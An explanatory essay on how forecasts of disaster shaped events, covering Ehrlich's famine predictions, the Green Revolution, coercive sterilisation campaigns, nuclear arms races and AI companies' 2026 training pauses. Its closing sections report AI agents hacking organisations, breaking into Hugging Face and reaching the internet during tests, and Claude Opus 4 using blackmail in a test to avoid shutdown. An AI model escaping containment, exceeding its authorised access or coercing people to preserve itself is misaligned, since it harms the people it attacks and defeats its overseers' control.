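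Ehrlich praised the Paddocks' scheme in *The Population Bomb*. In the prologue, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) has a later wording that gives the period as the 1970s and 1980s.

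The forecast in Ehrlich's prologue is unconditional. Someone who says that a famine will come whatever people do can't claim afterwards that people prevented it by heeding the warning. Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. He had told readers that the scenarios were only possibilities, but that caveat applied to some imagined futures later in the book, not to the prologue. He did concede in the prologue that growing more food could save many lives, though only as a "stay of execution" unless governments also controlled population.

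Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists. They built a computer model of how population, food, industry, pollution and mineral resources affect one another. In the model, if nobody changed course, industry used up the cheap minerals, industrial output and food production fell, and population then fell during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the assumed stock of minerals, the collapse came later and was caused by pollution. There was no collapse if they held population and industrial output steady early enough.

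Meadows and colleagues wrote in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends continued unchanged. *Reason* magazine describes their projections as "imminent economic collapse", but the hundred years do not end until 2072, so it is too early to say whether they were right.

### The record since 1968

| | Around 1968 | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| **World population** | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
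| **Deaths per 1,000 people a year** | 12 | 8 |
| **Life expectancy at birth** | 57 years | 73 years |
| **Undernourished people** | 37% in developing countries | 8.2% |
| **Children per woman** | About 5 | About 2.2 |

All of these figures except the number of children per woman come from Reason, which also reports that food per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The 8.2% is the United Nations figure for the whole world, so the fall in developing countries was somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

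According to Smithsonian magazine, a widely accepted count by the economist Stephen Devereux puts famine deaths in the 1970s at four to five million, most of them due to war. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's figure was at least 40 times too high. Large famines have since become much rarer. In *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy*, Ridley reports that famines with more than 100,000 deaths killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. But most of the earlier deaths happened in China, so much of this fall is due to the end of Mao's policies.

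Ehrlich and his wife Anne, the book's uncredited co-author, replied in 1990 that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Malnutrition kills many more people than famine, mainly by making children more vulnerable to infection. But it did so before 1968 too, and Ehrlich had predicted that the death rate would rise.

Paul Ehrlich was nearly right about population growth but wrong about food. He expected the world's population to double in about 35 years, and it took 43. So having fewer children, as he had urged, was not how people escaped the famine he predicted.

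He may also have been wrong about what causes famines. The economist Amartya Sen studied the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, in which perhaps a million people died, and found that there was more grain per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice soared, and they starved because they couldn't afford food. More people competing for less land may keep wages low, so population growth could still contribute to such a famine. But comparing the number of people with the amount of grain would not have predicted the one in 1974.

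### Who paid for the new seeds, and why

Traditional wheat grows tall, and its stalks fall over if farmers give it enough fertiliser to produce heavy heads of grain. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with varieties of Japanese descent whose short, stiff stems could carry much more grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice.

The rise in harvests that followed became known as the Green Revolution, after a speech that William Gaud, the head of the American government's aid agency, gave on 8 March 1968. Gaud (1968), in *The Green Revolution*, reported record yields and harvests. He had a reason to stress success, because he was trying to win support for aid to Asia just after the Tet Offensive had turned many Americans against the Vietnam War, as The Nation's *Where Hunger Goes* points out. But the figures support him. India's wheat harvest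 rose from a previous record of 12 million tons in 1964 to over 17 million in 1968, as the Indian geneticist Swaminathan records in *The Green Revolution*. The rains had returned after two years of drought, but better weather alone would hardly have produced a harvest 40% above the old record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, starts its crop programme in Mexico |
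| 1948 | Vogt publishes *Road to Survival* |
| 1956 | The foundation starts a programme in India |
| 1966 | India buys 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed |
| 1967 | The Paddocks publish *Famine 1975!* |
| March 1968 | Gaud reports record harvests |
| May 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* |
| February 1970 | A television appearance turns Ehrlich's book into a bestseller |

The Green Revolution began too early for Ehrlich or the Paddocks to have caused it. By the middle of 1970, when Ehrlich had only just become famous, Time was reporting that food experts now rarely issued the gloomy forecasts they had once made regularly.

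Earlier pessimists have a better claim. Perkins (1990), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956*, found that the foundation's scientists saw rapid population growth as the main source of hunger and communist subversion. He later called this belief the "population-national security theory". According to a review of his book published by IATP, an American institute for agricultural policy, the reasoning was that population growth would lead to hunger, and hunger to unrest, which communists would exploit. This was a conditional forecast of disaster, which the foundation thought higher yields could prevent.

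But the theory spread after the Second World War, so it can't explain why the Mexican programme began in 1943. One likely reason is that Henry Wallace, the incoming American vice-president, had visited Mexico in 1940 and urged the foundation to help its farmers. *Philanthropic Neo-Malthusianism*, a history of the Mexican programme, argues that ideas about overpopulation and the capacity of the land influenced the programme from the beginning. Even if Wallace's visit mattered more in 1943, fear of population growth had probably become a major motive by 1956, when the foundation expanded into India.

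The historian Nick Cullather argues in *The Hungry World* (2010) that American officials also saw Asia's poverty as a race between food and population. When drought struck India in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson released grain a little at a time and insisted that the Indian government invest more in farming. Indian officials had their own reasons to buy the seed, since two monsoons had failed and they resented depending on American food, and farmers then planted it because it was profitable.

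Borlaug (1968), writing in the same year as Ehrlich, explained that leaders had changed their minds as one country after another found its population growing faster than its food supply. He thought this had "given urgency to expanding food production". If so, leaders were responding at least partly to shortages they could already see. Similarly, governments acted much more decisively on CFCs once they had measurements as well as a forecast.

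Borlaug shared much of the pessimists' worry. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) reports that in his 1970 Nobel lecture he called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve and said that population control was essential too. But Swaminathan recalled at a World Food Prize meeting (2014) that books like the Paddocks' annoyed Borlaug. Borlaug thought better crops could prevent the famine in time, while the Paddocks thought it was too late for India. People who believed the Paddocks would have had little reason to send seed there.

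The Green Revolution is a plausible case of pessimism helping to prevent harm, but historians can't say how much difference the pessimism made. Mexico and India wanted more grain anyway, and the American government wanted allies. At most, fear of overpopulation probably brought money and attention to plant breeding some years earlier.

### What the new crops achieved

Even a few years could have mattered a lot. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender (2021) compared countries that benefited from the new crop varieties to different degrees and at different times, and estimated that the varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They calculated that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. There would also have been 223 million more people, because higher yields raised incomes and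 richer families had fewer children, whereas Malthus had expected more food to lead to more people.

It is more doubtful that the new crops prevented the famine Ehrlich predicted. Evenson and Gollin (2003) modelled a world in which developing countries got no new varieties after 1965. By 2000, yields in those countries would have been about 20% lower, food prices 35–66% higher, and calories per person 13–14% lower. According to the United Nations, people in developing countries had an average of about 2,680 calories a day in the late 1990s, up from about 2,050 in the mid-1960s. Taking 14% off the later figure leaves about 2,300, still above the mid-1960s average.

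On these estimates, the new crops saved a great many people from hunger, but their absence would not have caused hundreds of millions to starve. The model allows for farmers ploughing more land and rich countries exporting more grain, which would have made up part of the shortfall. A famine in one country may also not show up in an average, and India in the late 1960s had much less food to spare than the developing world as a whole had in 2000.

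Counting only famine deaths also understates what the new crop varieties did. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) studied 600,000 births across the developing world and estimated that the varieties had cut the share of infants who died by 2.4–5.3 percentage points, from about 18%. Most of the infants saved would have died of ordinary illnesses made worse by poor food, in years when nobody reported a famine.

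### How Ehrlich and others judged the book

In a 2009 article, *The Population Bomb Revisited*, the Ehrlichs admitted that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, but argued that high-yield farming had only postponed the crisis. They still thought their main argument was right, and that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic", because they had known so little about dangers such as climate change. They also claimed that the book had made many people aware of environmental problems.

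They may turn out to be right about the environment, but a forecast of famine in the 1970s doesn't become true if a different disaster happens a century later. When Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, the *New York Times* obituary called his predictions "premature", and several critics objected to the word. The *Los Angeles Times* asked which predictions had been premature, since life expectancy had reached record highs and food production had soared. Ridley thought the warning was already out of date when Ehrlich made it, because population growth was slowing and the new wheat was spreading.

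The criticism resumed in the autumn, when a leading scientific journal published a tribute that gave one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the tribute put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. But she credited Ehrlich with making specific forecasts that were easy to check, unlike vaguer ones that no outcome could refute.

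Ehrlich's defenders conceded a lot. Kovarik called the warnings overstated but plausible at the time, since other respected scientists had said similar things. Olivia Nater works for Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich co-founded. In *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, Nater (2026) accepted that he had been wrong about mass starvation and concluded that too much "doom-saying" is counterproductive. She argued that producing the extra food had damaged the climate, water and wildlife. Both writers credited modern farming with averting the famine, and neither claimed that the book had done so. Nater added that Ehrlich had not foreseen how successful modern farming would be.

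The book's political influence may also have been brief. A historian of American population debates writes in The Conversation that it made radical views easier to express, but that it had only a fleeting impact and may even have harmed the population movement. By the early 1970s many critics were attacking Ehrlich, and a decade later President Ronald Reagan was dismissing people who worried about scarce resources as "Doomsday prophets".

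### The bet with Julian Simon

Critics often mention a bet that Ehrlich lost to Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and made an imaginary purchase of $200 of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. In October 1990, Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the metals' combined price had fallen to about $424 after inflation.

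The terms favoured Ehrlich. Prices can't fall below zero, so he could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. But the starting date favoured Simon, because commodity prices had soared during the 1970s. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) calls Ehrlich wicked but says he would have done much better in a bet from 1970 to 1980. Kovarik writes that the five metals also rose in price during the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation, at least copper, nickel and tin were cheaper in 2000 than in 1990. The next big rise came after 2000, as China industrialised.

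Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in a little over 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900. Simon's victory is therefore weak evidence for his general view. An Ehrlich win would have shown equally little, because metal prices rise in booms and fall when new mines open, and neither has much to do with whether people can eat. A bet on grain would have tested the famine forecast better. After inflation, wheat, maize and rice each cost less than half as much in 2000 as in 1970.

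### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil rights. Her son Sanjay led a drive to sterilise people, mostly men. Many states required people to be sterilised to get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care and pay rises, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents refused. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes local officials with sterilisation quotas and police who rounded men up.

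Counts of the operations vary. Breakthrough Journal gives over six million for 1976, Demsas over eight million for 1976–77, and Smithsonian magazine over eight million for 1975 alone. The government's figures, which run from April to March, show about 2.6 million in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, which suggests that Smithsonian magazine assigned the 1976–77 total to the wrong year. An official inquiry later recorded over 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

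In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich had supported an Indian minister's proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children. He wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters and surgical instruments to help, and he called this "coercion in a good cause". Smithsonian magazine notes that he did not advocate the brutality of the later programmes, and he denied responsibility for it.

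There is little evidence that Paul Ehrlich caused the Indian sterilisations. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, his version of the *Nature* obituary, the geographer Dorling (2026) says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged them, but he doesn't trace how. India had had a national family-planning programme since 1952, and the plan Ehrlich endorsed was already an Indian one. Doug Ensminger was the Ford Foundation's representative in India from 1951 to 1970, though Breakthrough Journal presents him as one of those who joined in after Ehrlich's book appeared.

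If Ehrlich gets no credit for the Green Revolution because it started before his book, the same test should apply to the sterilisations. The wider fear of overpopulation, which he shared and spread, is more closely connected to both. American and international organisations had been funding and encouraging population control in India for years. During the emergency, Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said that India was at last "moving to effectively address its population problem".

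The campaign also set back population control. Gandhi lost the March 1977 election partly because of the sterilisations, and the number of operations fell to under a million the following year.

### China's one-child policy

In China, historians can trace the influence of one forecast in more detail. Song Jian was an engineer who worked on missile control systems. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), he met European control engineers on a trip abroad in 1978 and learned that some of them, inspired by the Club of Rome, were using their mathematics to plan population size.

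A control engineer works out which inputs, such as the angle of a missile's fin, will steer a system to a target. Song used the average number of children per woman as the input and the future population as the target. His team calculated that China's population would pass four billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each, and thought the country could support at most 650–700 million people well in the long run. If every couple has one child, each generation is about half as large as the one before, and only a rapid move to one child per couple would bring the population close to the team's target.

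The calculation assumed that fertility would stay at three children per woman unless the government intervened again, although it was already falling fast. Chinese women were having nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, largely because of an earlier, often coercive government campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Song's team took their idea of how many people China could support from Western estimates of natural limits, which, like Ehrlich's, made little allowance for better farming.

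Greenhalgh argues that Song's figures persuaded leaders in 1980 to quickly apply the one-child limit to almost everyone. Other scholars think Song was less important, because officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979 to raise income per person. So *The Limits to Growth* probably made the policy stricter, but China would very likely have restricted births without it. Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point* instead says that Ehrlich inspired the policy, though the evidence for a link to him is much weaker.

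Under the one-child policy, Chinese doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them forced. Smithsonian magazine says that officials may have coerced 100 million abortions over the life of the policy, but nobody knows how many of the women would have chosen one anyway. Breakthrough Journal cites an estimate of 20 million "missing girls", whose parents aborted or killed them, mostly because they wanted a son. The policy contributed by giving parents fewer chances to have a boy, but it was not the only cause, because parents in India and South Korea, which had no one-child limit, also aborted many girls.

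It is also unclear how many births China's policy prevented. In Thailand, fertility fell from over five children per woman in 1970 to about two in 1990 without compulsion. The abuses in China made it easier for conservatives to attack voluntary family planning everywhere, according to the historian in The Conversation.

Voluntary programmes also got some of their funding because people feared overpopulation. Dorling credits the Ehrlichs for this because the programmes gave more women control over whether to have children. There is good evidence that such programmes can lower fertility. In 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh began visiting women at home in about half the villages to offer contraceptives, while the other villages received only the usual government services. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz (2007) estimated that by 1996 fertility had fallen about 15% further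 in the villages with home visits.

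## Nuclear weapons and AI: fear as a cause of races and of restraint

Fear has had mixed effects in the case of nuclear weapons, as it has with population growth. Scientists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the United States to look into building one, and fear of nuclear war may since have helped stop leaders from using such weapons. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now compare their work to the atomic bomb project.

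### The German bomb

In early 1939 two German chemists announced that they had split the uranium atom. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), the news made other scientists fear that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. One of them was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power. In a letter dated 2 August 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a single bomb carried in by boat might destroy a whole port. They also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. A friend of Roosevelt's delivered the letter in October.

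The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* credits the letter with launching what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it began with only $6,000 and little happened for two years. American officials became serious in 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. The British work had begun with a memorandum by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were also afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. That fear mattered a great deal, though the letter itself may have mattered less than its fame suggests.

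The fear was reasonable, because German physicists had started their own uranium project in April 1939. But in 1942 the German army concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and by 1945 German scientists still had no working reactor. C. P. Snow, a British wartime official and former scientist, recalled that well-informed people thought a Nazi bomb was possible until 1944. Late that year, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. In August 1945, American atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Japan, a country that nobody had expected to build an atomic bomb.

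Einstein regretted his part, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him saying that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would "have never lifted a finger."

The Germans never built a bomb, but the forecast that they would helped to bring about a Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Stalin's spies were also reporting the secret work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

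Somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, because the basic physics was public. But the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and it is hard to imagine a government spending that much on an uncertain weapon in peacetime, so fear of Germany probably brought the bomb forward by some years. The cost-loss rule easily justifies the decision to start, since a Nazi monopoly of the bomb, even if unlikely, would have been a catastrophe. Continuing after 1944 needed some other justification. Like the officials who ordered the swine flu vaccine, the project's leaders had set no point at which they would reconsider.

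### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was building a dangerous lead in missiles. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) describes how this "missile gap" influenced the very tight 1960 presidential election, in which John F. Kennedy promised to close it.

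American intelligence agencies had contributed to the scare. Their *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1960, since published by the US State Department, projected that the Soviet Union would have 140–200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. By the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), satellite photographs had led most of the agencies to lower their figure drastically, though Air Force intelligence still thought about 50 launchers likely. A 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department, shows that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers.

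| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, 1960 | 140–200 |
| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | About 50 |
| Most other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Intelligence agencies, looking back in 1963 | 4, not counting the test site |

The CIA talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* admits that the intelligence agencies "grossly overestimated" the Soviet programme, but argues that they did not cause the scare alone. The agencies kept their estimates secret, and politicians on both sides publicly used parts of them to compare Soviet missiles with American plans.

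The mistake affected what governments built. Kennedy sped up missile production soon after taking office, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is good evidence that the forecast changed decisions, because McNamara was admitting his own government's error. The forecast may not have been the only reason for the buildup, though, since the Air Force had wanted far more than 1,000 missiles.

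Soviet leaders now faced a real missile gap that favored the United States. Most historians think this was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. Afterwards the Soviet Union built ICBMs so fast that by about 1970 it had more than the United States. The forecast of a Soviet lead came true a decade late, probably in part because of how the United States had responded to it. Merton used arms races as an example of self-fulfilling prophecy.

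### Dated forecasts of nuclear war

In December 1960 Snow told American scientists that they had to choose between the risks of an agreement to stop nuclear tests and the certain consequences of having none. Without an agreement, he said in the published speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, the arms race would speed up, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years, and within ten years "some of those bombs are going off". Other experts made similar forecasts.

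| Forecaster | What would happen | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **C. P. Snow, 1960** | Nuclear bombs going off by 1970 | No agreement on tests |
| **Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist, 1960** | A cataclysm before 2000, perhaps before 1965 | No more serious thought about strategy |
| **Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979** | A nuclear world war, with no date | None: he thought nothing could prevent it |

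None of these things has happened. Snow was right that China would have the bomb, which it tested in 1964, but wrong that several other states would have it by 1966. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which his defenders could say met his condition. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and the two superpowers went on to hold hundreds of them and kept enlarging their arsenals. The arms race he feared went ahead, but the explosions did not follow. Kahn's condition is so vague that nobody can say whether people met it.

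Snow called his forecast a "statistical fact", arguing that if enough states have enough bombs, some will eventually go off through accident, folly or madness. That argument may be right, but it doesn't establish when. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of an explosion within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. A 99% chance within ten years would require a risk of about 37% every year, and Snow had no evidence for a risk that high.

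### Did fear restrain leaders?

The most vivid evidence about a leader concerns President Ronald Reagan. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast the following month. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

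The diary entry records Reagan's fear at the time, but it doesn't show that the film changed his policy. He concluded from the film that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. He already believed both, and had said publicly in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. That autumn he also had a briefing on the American war plan, and then learned that Soviet officials had apparently feared a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. He later wrote that he was surprised to learn Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. According to a popular story, he sent the film's director a telegram crediting the film with a part in the arms talks, but the director has said the telegram is a myth.

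Gorbachev gave a scientific forecast some of the credit for his pursuit of arms control. In late 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Soviet scientists ran similar models. In 2000 Gorbachev recalled that this work had been a great stimulus to act. But he was speaking long afterwards, and he had other strong reasons to want arms control, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. By then other modellers had calculated a milder cooling, although more recent simulations have again found severe effects.

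The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003) that mass protest was a major reason for nuclear restraint. He relies largely on government records and interviews with officials, so he can show that officials worried about the protesters. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is one of his better cases. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, partly to answer huge demonstrations there. Some of his advisers supported the offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse. Gorbachev eventually accepted much the same terms. Reagan might not have made the offer without the protests, but the treaty also depended on Gorbachev's willingness to accept it.

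Scientists also helped lead the movement. The chemist Linus Pauling collected about 11,000 scientists' signatures against nuclear tests, and *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) quotes his view that scientists had "a special responsibility" on questions of nuclear war. The campaign against testing probably contributed to the 1963 treaty, but it was largely about a harm people could already measure, since radioactive strontium from the tests was accumulating in children's teeth. The treaty also came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. As with CFCs, it is hard to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of what people had already seen.

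In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues for a different kind of restraint, in which American leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Her best evidence is that in 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo so that they could use atomic weapons in Korea. The taboo also helps to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none to retaliate with. But it may be weak among voters. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo was also only partly a response to forecasts of disaster, since much of the revulsion behind it came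 from Hiroshima.

### Deterrence and luck

Many strategists think that nuclear-armed states have avoided war mainly because each expects the other to retaliate. Deterrence also relies on a conditional forecast of disaster, which each government makes to its rival. On this account, fear kept the peace only because the weapons existed, and campaigners might have made war more likely if they had got rid of them. The scientists of 1939 might even deserve some credit for the peace. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that the weapons made much difference. He thinks that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar borders would have kept the superpowers from fighting anyway.

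Luck may also have played a large part. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live system at the American missile-warning headquarters in Colorado, and screens there and at other command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He didn't expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have fired their own missiles if he had reported a real attack.

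In both cases, officers reduced the danger by doubting the worse forecast. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the prophecy of doom would be very dangerous in a warning centre, because the response to a predicted nuclear attack is a nuclear attack. Estimating the probability of war from such incidents is a separate statistical question.

### Why nobody can measure the effect

Researchers could model the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol, but a model of a world without Hiroshima, the peace movement or *The Day After* would have to predict how frightened leaders behave in a crisis, which is the question in dispute. Researchers also have no unprepared country to use as a comparison, as they did for the Y2K bug, because the superpowers were in the same cold war.

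The absence of nuclear war is very weak evidence that warnings helped, even if their effect was large. Suppose the risk of nuclear war would have been 1% a year without warnings, and that warnings halved it to 0.5%. Over the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 46% (0.99⁷⁷) without warnings and about 68% (0.995⁷⁷) with them, which is only about one and a half times as high.

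Historians have to rely on diaries, minutes and memoirs. These can establish that a leader was afraid, and sometimes that fear affected a decision, but not that a war would otherwise have happened. They better support the claim that fear led governments to build weapons, because the Manhattan Project and the Minuteman program took place, whereas an averted war can't be observed.

### AI companies founded on fear of AI

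The founders of some AI companies have reasoned much as Szilard did. Sam Altman, then an investor in start-ups, described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later, in May 2015, he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, someone other than Google should do it first, and he asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". They co-founded OpenAI that December.

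Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the founders thought a careful company could reduce the overall risk from AI by setting an example that others would have to match, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

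Critics think Anthropic does more harm by speeding up AI development than good by setting an example on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as towards better safety. Some also blame the people who warned about AI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for years that AI might kill everyone, had done more than anyone to speed up its development. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but he knew first-hand how the decision to start OpenAI was made.

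The comparison with 1939 is imperfect because Szilard's rival turned out to have no serious programme, whereas Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and had plenty of money and computers. AI was also going to be profitable, so companies would have built it even if fear had played no part. Warnings probably brought money and talented people into the field earlier, but nobody has a good estimate of how much earlier.

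### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, but no major company did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had.

Several pauses followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

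| 2026 | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model had critical hacking abilities |
| **August** | Anthropic paused some training | Its models had hacked three organisations during tests |
| **September** | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Further incidents, including a model that got onto the internet |
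| **November** | Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's pauses in August and September clearly followed incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives both the attack and the coming model's abilities as reasons for the first pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the September pause came hours after the company disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links that pause to a model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI restarted the training on 1 October, after having AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems and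 fixing the flaws they found.

Forecasts also had some influence. In July, more than 1,100 people, many of them AI company staff, signed a letter warning that companies might soon automate AI research and lose control of the results. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited the letter for the August pauses. It also quotes a commentator, believed to work at OpenAI, who asked companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

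The forecasts also made the incidents important. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed Amodei because he thought that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Someone with no expectations about future AI might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause prompted only by a forecast. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that the company had acted "proactively". But only two months earlier, he had named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down.

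Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing to investors, and it kept releasing products. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it could have brought legal trouble. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Amodei recommends 60–90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure.

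### Models that learn from gloomy predictions

AI models learn from text that includes forecasts and stories about AI turning against people, so a model might learn to behave as the forecasters feared. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. But according to Silicon Canals, the researchers favoured a narrower explanation, that gaps in the model's safety training had let behaviour from its earlier training re-emerge.

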